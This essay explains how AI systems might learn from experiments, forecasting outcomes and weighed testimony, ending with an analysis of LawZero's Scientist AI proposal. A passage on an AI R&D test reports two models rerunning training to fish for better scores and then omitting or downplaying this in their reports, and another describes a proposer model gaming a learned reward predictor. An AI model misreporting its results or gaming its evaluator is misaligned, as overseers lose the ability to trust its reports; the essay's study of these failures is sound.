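People with the bacteria have ulcers four times as often as people without them (16% against 4%). Perhaps the bacteria cause the extra ulcers. Or perhaps 10% of people get ulcers for unrelated reasons, and the bacteria then settle more easily in a damaged stomach, so they live in 80% of stomachs with ulcers and about 47% of the others. Both explanations predict the same four numbers, so examining a million more people in the same way would not help to choose between them.

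An intervention would show whether the bacteria cause ulcers or the ulcers come first. Suppose the doctors pick 1,000 people by lottery and keep the bacteria out of their stomachs, and leave another 1,000 alone. If the bacteria cause ulcers, about 40 people in the first group will have one, compared with 100 in the second. If the ulcers come first, about 100 people in each group will have one. The lottery matters because people who chose the treatment for themselves might also eat better or smoke less.

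Careful observation can sometimes help identify a cause. If doctors examined the same people every year, they could see whether the bacteria or the ulcer came first, although something else, such as crowded housing, might still cause both.

An intervention also provides evidence only about what it tests. Giving patients drugs that reduce stomach acid healed their ulcers, which seemed to confirm the textbooks of 1980. But the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. When researchers gave patients antibiotics that cleared the bacteria, most of the ulcers did not return.

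### Why not just read about experiments?

A training corpus contains reports of a huge number of experiments, including trials of antibiotics for ulcers. A model can learn what causes ulcers from these reports, as most doctors did, without treating a single patient. So it is not obvious why a system would need to run its own experiments.

Experiments let a system choose what to test. In 1980 hardly anyone had tried to cure ulcers by clearing an infection, because hardly anyone thought an infection caused them. Since that consensus had influenced which experiments were done, a model could have read every published trial without learning whether the treatment worked.

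Published results also cover only what happened before publication, so a programmer can't learn from them whether last night's update broke the company's website.

A system that runs its own experiment also doesn't depend on anyone to report the result. In the earlier example of selective publication, a positive result from a published trial multiplied the odds that a drug worked by only about 2, but one from a trial that the system ran itself would multiply them by 16. But the system must count all of its trials, because counting only the positive ones would recreate the problem of selective publication. If it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a positive result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be positive.

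### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton think that AI systems will have to learn mainly from experiments and observed outcomes. They imagine a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of people 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events as the work of spirits in things. A system trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that can't do this, however sophisticated, will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

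Silver and Sutton make the same argument about human ratings. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already expect to taste good, so a system trained on such judgments cannot discover a better recipe that experts underrate. Someone who eats the cake can find it better or worse than expected. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the result "grounded", and it can come from people as well as from instruments. Their main example of learning by trial is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

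The history supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Experiments were essential for showing which ideas were right, but they didn't always come before the ideas. General relativity came four years before the eclipse photographs that tested it. A system with only text might therefore propose a theory that goes beyond the knowledge of its time, but it couldn't make the new measurement that would persuade everyone else.

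*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blogger's reply, agrees with the paper's direction, arguing that fixed datasets describe the past. Another blog post, *Entry #3*, calls the paper a manifesto of "unsubstantiated optimism". It objects that nobody yet knows how to specify such a system's goals precisely, or how to let it explore without causing harm when the stakes are high. The second objection is serious in medicine, where a system can't be allowed to learn safe doses by trying unsafe ones.

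*Entry #3* adds that the system would need to learn causes, not just correlations, from its stream of data. Acting in the world helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a health assistant recommends rest only to users who are already tired. In its records, people who rest will be more tired than people who don't, so it could conclude that rest is bad for them. To learn what rest does, it would have to vary its advice for reasons unrelated to how tired people are, as the doctors did with their lottery.

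### Code and checkable answers

Outcomes correct language models most directly in programming, where a model can write a function, run it, read the error message and try again. All five of Reynolds's conditions can hold here, though independence fails if the model also wrote the tests and misunderstood the task in the same way when writing them.

Measurements can also supply the correct answers in training. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how much faster one program will run than another on a given graphics chip. The model receives a reward if it picks the right one of eight ranges, and further rewards depend on how well it spreads its probability over all eight. The right range is determined by timing the programs, so the model would gain no reward from a popular but mistaken belief about what makes code fast.

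Running every experiment is expensive, so developers may want a second model to predict the results instead. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how this can fail. One model proposed changes to how language models are trained, and a predictor estimated how well each change would work. When the predictor never saw new results, its estimates drifted upwards, and after 96 training steps they exceeded the real rewards by about 2.0 points. By step 64, one kind of proposal that the predictor overrated had grown from 30% of the total to 79%. The proposing model had learned to make proposals that scored well with the predictor, much as a model can learn to give answers that human raters like, and only real experiments showed that the scores were too high. In a second version, the researchers periodically updated the predictor with the results of real runs. The overrated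 kind of proposal fell to 8% of the total after the first update, and after the fourth the gap between estimated and real rewards was only 0.17 points.

Rewarding right answers can also make a model overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that if a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance, a model has every reason to guess. The remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate about that as well. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, use an equivalent rule. If the model states a confidence of *q*, its reward is

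- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong

If an answer's chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives only 0.20. The rule gives little incentive to attempt hard questions, since the average reward for an answer with a 5% chance of being right is at most 0.0025. Chandak and colleagues found that the rule worked best when combined with a separate reward for right answers.

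Reynolds points out that this kind of training improves what a model inherits but doesn't provide ongoing correction. The checker corrects the model during training but is usually absent when people use the model. A model that learned arithmetic this way can add up a shop's takings, but it can't tell whether the till's figures were right.

### Learning from events

Forecasting provides questions with checkable answers in politics, business and other subjects where there is no code to compile or theorem to prove. It also has an advantage over most tests of knowledge, because nobody can have recorded the outcome before the event.

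Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events between July 2024 and early 2025. For each question, the model received only news articles from before a certain date and gave a probability. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, so confident errors lowered the reward sharply. They then tested it on 293 later questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

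| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 | 22 points |
| Before training, middle of seven attempts | 0.239 | 23 points |
| A model seven times as large | 0.211 | 19 points |
| After training | 0.179 | 10 points |

Learning from outcomes helped a great deal, but asking the untrained model seven times hardly helped, which fits the earlier finding that a model's repeated answers share the same errors.

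Another language model labeled the outcomes using later news reports, so the answer key was still testimony. It was much better testimony than the forecasts, though, because a reporter writing the day after an election knows who won, and any mistakes in the report have little to do with what people expected beforehand.

Chandak and colleagues used news on a larger scale. From about 248,000 articles, they produced 52,183 open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. They preferred these to yes-or-no questions, which bad reasoning has an even chance of getting right, because training then rewards the bad reasoning. Many of the draft questions gave away their answers, and a model trained on those became worse at forecasting. After the researchers removed the giveaways, a model with eight billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones on events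 from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting.

Both groups used events that were already over, since waiting for new ones is slow. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that records a model's forecast and the steps that led to it, then waits for the outcome before assigning the reward. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), live rewards are few and arrive late, but the outcomes of old questions may already be in a model's pretraining data. A fair test therefore needs questions that were still open during training.

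### How good are the forecasts?

Metaculus runs such a test every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. This was in effect a tie, because chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

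Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system. A team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that, on another test called ForecastBench, AI systems do about as well as people with outstanding forecasting records.

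Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of such people, disputes that the two are equal. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. In the paper's example, the company's own forecasters hardly reacted to prominent news, because the US central bank had given no signal, and they proved right. The company has an obvious interest in making this objection, but the objection is good. A system that repeats the market price is only reporting a consensus, so the questions that matter are those on which it disagrees with the market.

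A system can also forecast accurately without knowing the causes. In the example of the 1,000 patients, bacteria predict ulcers equally well whether they cause the ulcers or arrive after them.

### Models with an experiment budget

A model that can run experiments won't necessarily learn from them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

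On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method.

Both models nevertheless reported progress, after repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is like running 20 trials of a useless drug and counting only the best. In Reynolds's terms, the facts reached the models and they detected the failure, but this did not change what they claimed.

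Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, mainly by rebuilding part of that method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to build it, but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Even for systems that could run their own tests, having read about the method was more useful than experimenting, though neither model matched the original result.

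This was a single hard task. Owen and Bye stress that models are improving very quickly and that those of a year earlier would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks with easily verified success, where AI systems now make real progress, from research in which someone has to decide what would count as success.

### Automated laboratories

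Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to operate telescopes remotely and control robotic arms in laboratories. In an automated laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and instruments send the result back to the program, which chooses the next experiment.

Suppose a new alloy turns brittle at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees. If the program always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests will find the temperature to within one degree. Ten published tests at evenly spaced temperatures would only narrow it to a range of about 93 degrees. But robots can't speed up the process they are studying, so finding out whether the alloy rusts within a year still takes a year. And if a robot always adds slightly too much of one metal, every result will be wrong in the same way.

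### What measurement cannot settle

Nearly everyone who uses an instrument relies on other people's word that it works. Suppose a test for lead is reliable unless the supplier mislabelled the reference sample used to calibrate it, in which case the test reports everything as safe. If the chance of mislabelling is 2%, a "safe" result multiplies the odds that a sample is safe by 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. Repeating the test a hundred times leaves the figure at 50, because every repeat relies on the same label. A "safe" result from a second instrument, calibrated with another supplier's reference sample and with its own 2% chance of a mislabelled sample, would raise it to 2,500.

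Measurement still leaves a system dependent on some testimony, but it changes which testimony matters. In 1980 a doctor with a microscope relied on the people who made the lenses. Those people had no opinion about ulcers, and their mistakes would have been unrelated to the mistakes in medical textbooks.

Many questions can't be settled by running an experiment or waiting for an outcome. No experiment can establish who wrote an unsigned letter in 1790, and researchers may not infect children to study a disease. Other outcomes come too late to be useful in training. Turtel and colleagues used questions that were settled within days or weeks, and a model that learns to forecast next month's events may learn little about the effects of a pension reform over 40 years.

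People therefore often measure something quicker or easier than what they want to know. Developers judge a model's programming by its score on standard tests, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of one popular test, SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that adapts to such a test is responding to a real outcome, but one that doesn't reliably show how well it programs. Doctors made a more harmful mistake of this kind in the 1980s, when they gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can be a sign of danger. Heart monitors showed that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a trial that counted deaths then found more among patients who took the drugs than among those who took a placebo.

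## Can a model be trained to treat statements as evidence?

When no experiment or outcome can settle a question, a system must rely mostly on what people have said. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to reproduce people's statements. Historians and detectives instead ask why someone made a statement, and its truth is only one possible reason. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model, called Scientist AI, to reason this way. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the project, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it.

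Scientist AI would answer with a probability instead of a passage of text. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns 0.05. LawZero's main aim is safety, but how the system would learn from text is also directly relevant to whether it could track truth.

### From raw text to a probability

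The method relies on the fact that a report of a false statement can be true. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If a program rewrites a corpus to attribute every doubtful statement to its source, the result can be almost entirely true, however many of the original statements were false.

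The full process has four steps:

1. A program splits the text into records and puts each one into one of two forms. A *communication act* records that someone said something, with the source, place and date. The factual form states that something is so, and the program uses it only for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs that someone has run, and proved statements. Anything else becomes a communication act.
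2. When a communication act makes a claim, a part of the system called the Explainer proposes possible causes of it. One of them must be that the claim is true. Others might be the writer's job, beliefs or wish to persuade. These causes are *latent variables*, meaning that the data do not show them directly and the system has to infer them. The system writes them in the factual form too, as hypotheses.
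3. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how probable each cause is, and how probable the record would be given those causes. Training adjusts the estimates until they account for the records well and are consistent with each other.
4. To find out whether a claim is true, a user asks about it in the factual form. The Predictor either answers directly or averages its answers over several sets of causes that the Explainer proposes.

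Training aims at each claim's posterior probability, given all the records. The starting probabilities favour explanations with short descriptions.

Suppose many web pages say the Earth is flat. An ordinary model reduces its penalty by giving those words a higher probability in similar contexts. Scientist AI would have to explain why people wrote the claim. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the best explanation would be that a group of people hold a false belief, because a flat Earth would conflict with everything else in the data about the planet. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models seldom endorse conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, and said the greater problem was errors and biases that most people share.

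### Interested and disinterested sources

Suppose the claim is that a food supplement improves memory. Companies that sell the supplement say it works 90% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Laboratories with nothing to gain say it works 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Otherwise, each source says that it doesn't work. If the claim starts at even odds and the sources judge independently, Bayes' rule gives these results:

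| What the sources say | Odds that the supplement works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One seller says it works | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| Ten sellers say it works | 3.25 to 1 | 76% |
| One laboratory says it works | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten sellers say it works and one laboratory says it doesn't | 0.81 to 1 | 45% |
| One seller says it doesn't work | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |

Each seller's praise multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or 1.125, so ten sellers provide slightly less evidence than one laboratory. If a laboratory disagrees with ten sellers, the supplement probably doesn't work, even though ten of the eleven sources say it does. A model that reproduced those proportions regardless of source would generate the claim that it works 91% of the time. The last row shows that a seller's admission is much stronger evidence than a seller's praise, because sellers seldom make one.

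Repetition can still mislead the model even when every source is named. Praise from 100 independent sellers would raise the odds to about 130,000 to 1. If all 100 had copied one press release, their statements would count as one, and the probability would be 53%. To get this right, the Explainer would have to propose the press release as a common cause, and it would also have to propose one for the Pravda network's reprinted articles. Bengio and colleagues expect their method to partly protect against planted text, but acknowledge that an attacker might target the program that rewrites the text.

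The system may also not know whether a source has an interest. Suppose half of the people who write about the supplement are secretly paid by sellers and behave like them, while the others behave like the laboratories. If one writer says that it works, there is a 63% chance that the writer is paid. The supplement has a 53% chance of working if the writer is paid and an 80% chance otherwise. The average, weighted by how likely each explanation is, is

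0.63 × 53% + 0.37 × 80% ≈ 63%

The Predictor would do this kind of averaging in the fourth step. If the system later learned that the writer was paid, the probability that the supplement works would fall to 53%, because the payment is enough to explain the praise.

The system would have to estimate the figures of 90% and 80% from claims that measurements can check, or from how often sources agree, though agreement is misleading when sources share errors. Small mistakes in these estimates matter. If sellers would praise a useless supplement 90% of the time instead of 80%, their praise would not be evidence that it works, and the right answer after ten favourable statements would be 50%, not 76%.

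### What the paper proves and what it assumes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes its case as one that rests on assumptions. For the parts that concern truth, the position is as follows:

| Part of the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the text | Requirements only, with no finished algorithm |
| The quantity that training minimises | Requirements only: it must be lowest when the Predictor matches the posterior |
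| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved from the previous assumption |
| Facts about the world do much of the work in the best explanations of what people say | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning in every field | Assumed, with an informal argument |

If the Predictor gives a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, the two differ by more than five percentage points. So if training makes differences of that size rare, it also makes this kind of overconfidence rare. The proof assumes that training brings the Predictor that close to the posterior. That assumption is hard to justify, because nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large body of text.

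Even a perfect match would not guarantee true answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting probabilities are poor. In 1980, for example, doctors generally accepted that stress and acid caused ulcers, although bacteria caused many of them. If 90% of the claims doctors generally accepted at the time were true, a system with no other evidence about ulcers would have been right to be 90% sure of the stress and acid explanation.

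### Deciding what counts as a fact

The program that rewrites the text has to decide which statements to put in the factual form. A statement in that form counts as something the system has observed, so its posterior is 1 from the start and no later evidence can lower it. If the program wrongly treats a fact as a claim, the system loses some information but can still infer that the claim is true, whereas it cannot correct the mistake if the program treats a claim as a fact. Bengio and colleagues therefore make the communication act the default.

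Some of the published examples are less cautious. Bengio and colleagues put "The Earth orbits the Sun" in the factual form, and LawZero does the same with the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both claims are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements, and neither is itself a measurement, a program's output or a proof. A developer who followed these examples in 1980 could have entered "acid causes ulcers" as an established fact. Wiblin outlined a quick prototype whose facts would include only statements that 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio said that this was the plan. Such a prototype would treat a very strong consensus as truth, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

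Bengio argues that the system needs facts mainly to learn how the factual form works. A theorem about prime numbers is unrelated to psychology, but it can teach the system the difference between stating something and reporting that someone said it. Bengio therefore expects a small share of errors among the facts to make little difference. That is plausible for learning the form, but it doesn't fix the mistaken entries themselves. It would be safer to follow the paper's definition strictly and treat every scientific conclusion as a claim.

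Measurements are also hard to classify. A figure of 3.2 mg of lead in a laboratory report might be a direct measurement or a communication act in which a chemist claims to have made one. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. In the later interview, he suggested that scientific observations might need a form of their own, since instruments are imprecise and experimenters sometimes cheat.

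Mathematics and computing avoid most of these difficulties. A developer can run millions of programs and record what each one prints, and Bengio considers this the most important source of facts. But these facts are furthest from the subjects where people most need help deciding whom to believe.

### Does "true" come to mean "accepted"?

Some fields have many statements but hardly any measurements. Suppose most historians say that a tax revolt brought down a certain kingdom. The system could explain their agreement by supposing that the revolt did bring it down, or that historians generally accept that it did. If historians repeat an accepted view equally often whether or not it is right, both explanations predict the same books and articles, so training on more of them would not help the system choose between the two.

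Requiring every explanation to include "X is true" guarantees that the system has a variable with that name, but the system could still learn to use it to represent whether people accept X. A user who asked a question in the factual form would then receive the consensus as if it were a fact. Bengio said in the 2025 talk that this sort of drift in meaning could not be completely ruled out, although there were arguments against it.

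Bengio and colleagues reply that the factual form should keep its meaning because the system uses the same language everywhere. It learns from mathematics, code and scientific data what it means for something to be true, and combines this with what it has learned about kings and taxes. They also argue that a single fact can explain many different records. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous explains laboratory reports, safety labels and hospital records in many languages, which a system without that fact would have to explain separately. A variable whose meaning had drifted should fit such varied evidence less well. Bengio and colleagues present these points as assumptions that experiments need to test.

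The second argument works well against a system that treats every statement in isolation, but is weaker against one that represents what people accept, because an accepted view also explains textbooks, lectures and exam answers in many languages. "Most historians accept X" is also a fact about the world, not a communication act. A system could therefore satisfy the paper's assumption that facts explain much of what people say, even if those facts were mostly about people's opinions.

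A system gains from tracking truth rather than acceptance only where truth helps it predict something else. Suppose 90% of accepted claims in a field are true, so the odds that an accepted claim is true start at 9 to 1. Suppose the corpus also holds five independent measurements, each three times as probable if the claim is false. Together they are 243 times as probable if the claim is false, so the odds fall to 9 to 243, a probability of about 4%. Without such evidence, the probability would stay at 90%. A few measurements can therefore outweigh a profession's opinion, and a system that confused truth with acceptance would predict those measurements badly. In 1980, examinations of stomach samples for bacteria could have been such measurements.

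Wiblin asked whether a system that had learned from mathematics and science might fail completely in a field like psychology. Bengio answered that it would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That is the right behaviour if the system understands the question. Suppose 70% of the accepted claims in a field are true. A system that reads "true" correctly should give an accepted claim 70%, but one that reads it as "accepted" would give nearly 100%. A system that was unsure which meaning was intended, and gave both equal weight, would answer about 85%, which is still overconfident.

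### An experiment that could decide

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of whether the factual form keeps its meaning. One compares answers to "X is true" with answers to "someone said X", and others check that answers stay the same when researchers reword or translate a claim. These tests would expose a badly confused system, but a system that had mistaken acceptance for truth could pass most of them, because an accepted view is still accepted when translated. A more useful suggestion is to test the factual form on subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts. Researchers would need to score those answers against a key that does not come from the same statements.

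An invented world would provide one. Suppose a program creates thousands of machines and randomly decides whether each one is powerful and whether it is durable. Manufacturers and independent testers then make statements about both properties, following the same habits as the sellers and laboratories in the supplement example. The training text includes all these statements, but it includes measurements of power only. It also includes buyers' guides, which repeat whatever most manufacturers say.

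The system could use the measurements of power to learn that manufacturers exaggerate and testers usually don't. The researchers would then ask about durability in the factual form. If ten manufacturers call a machine durable and one tester disagrees, the answer should be about 45%. An answer close to 100% would suggest that the system was reporting the accepted view. The researchers could also change the text of the buyers' guides and nothing else. The answers should stay the same, because the guides only copy other sources.

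Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers should first check that the system weighs the sources correctly on power, using machines whose measurements they had held back. Otherwise, a failure on durability might mean only that the system had never learned to weigh sources. They should also train another model on the same labelled text without requiring it to consider whether each claim is true. If that model did equally well, developers could use labels alone and skip the more complicated training.

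Even a good result would not show that the system reports everything it has worked out. Bengio and colleagues accept that their approach only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might hold information it never puts into words.

### Experiments with labelled text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues labelled the sources of statements with random tags during training, and found that the tags changed how much their model learned from each source. But a tag's good record could also outweigh evidence against a particular statement. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by estimating the truth of each claim separately from the reliability of its source.

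In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, every question included an agent's name, so the model always answered as that agent. The factual form is meant to let a user ask what is true without choosing a speaker. Neither experiment tested whether a model can learn to answer such questions in a field where it was trained only on claims.

In the experiment with insecure computer code, a model learned to write the code despite warnings, which is a reason for caution. Scientist AI should be less vulnerable because it assigns probabilities to whole statements instead of continuing passages of text. That advantage depends on the network keeping the two forms separate.

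### No prototype results yet

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a model trained in this way. Its research page describes Scientist AI and related work but lists no test of a model trained on rewritten text. LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026 that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, still describes the system as under construction.

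Bengio outlined two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. This would be the fairer test of the method, because the new models would never have learned from unlabelled text. In the other, LawZero would continue training a larger pretrained model on rewritten text. This would be much cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the model would start with everything it had learned from ordinary pretraining, including shared errors.

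Both experiments would measure whether the models become more honest without losing ability. Honesty here means reporting what the model has concluded, so a model that had taken "true" to mean "accepted" could score well. Bengio said that when LawZero gave openly available models a little more training on anything, their scores on standard tests fell, probably because the models had been fitted too closely to those tests. LawZero will therefore need other tests to tell whether its own training makes a model less capable.
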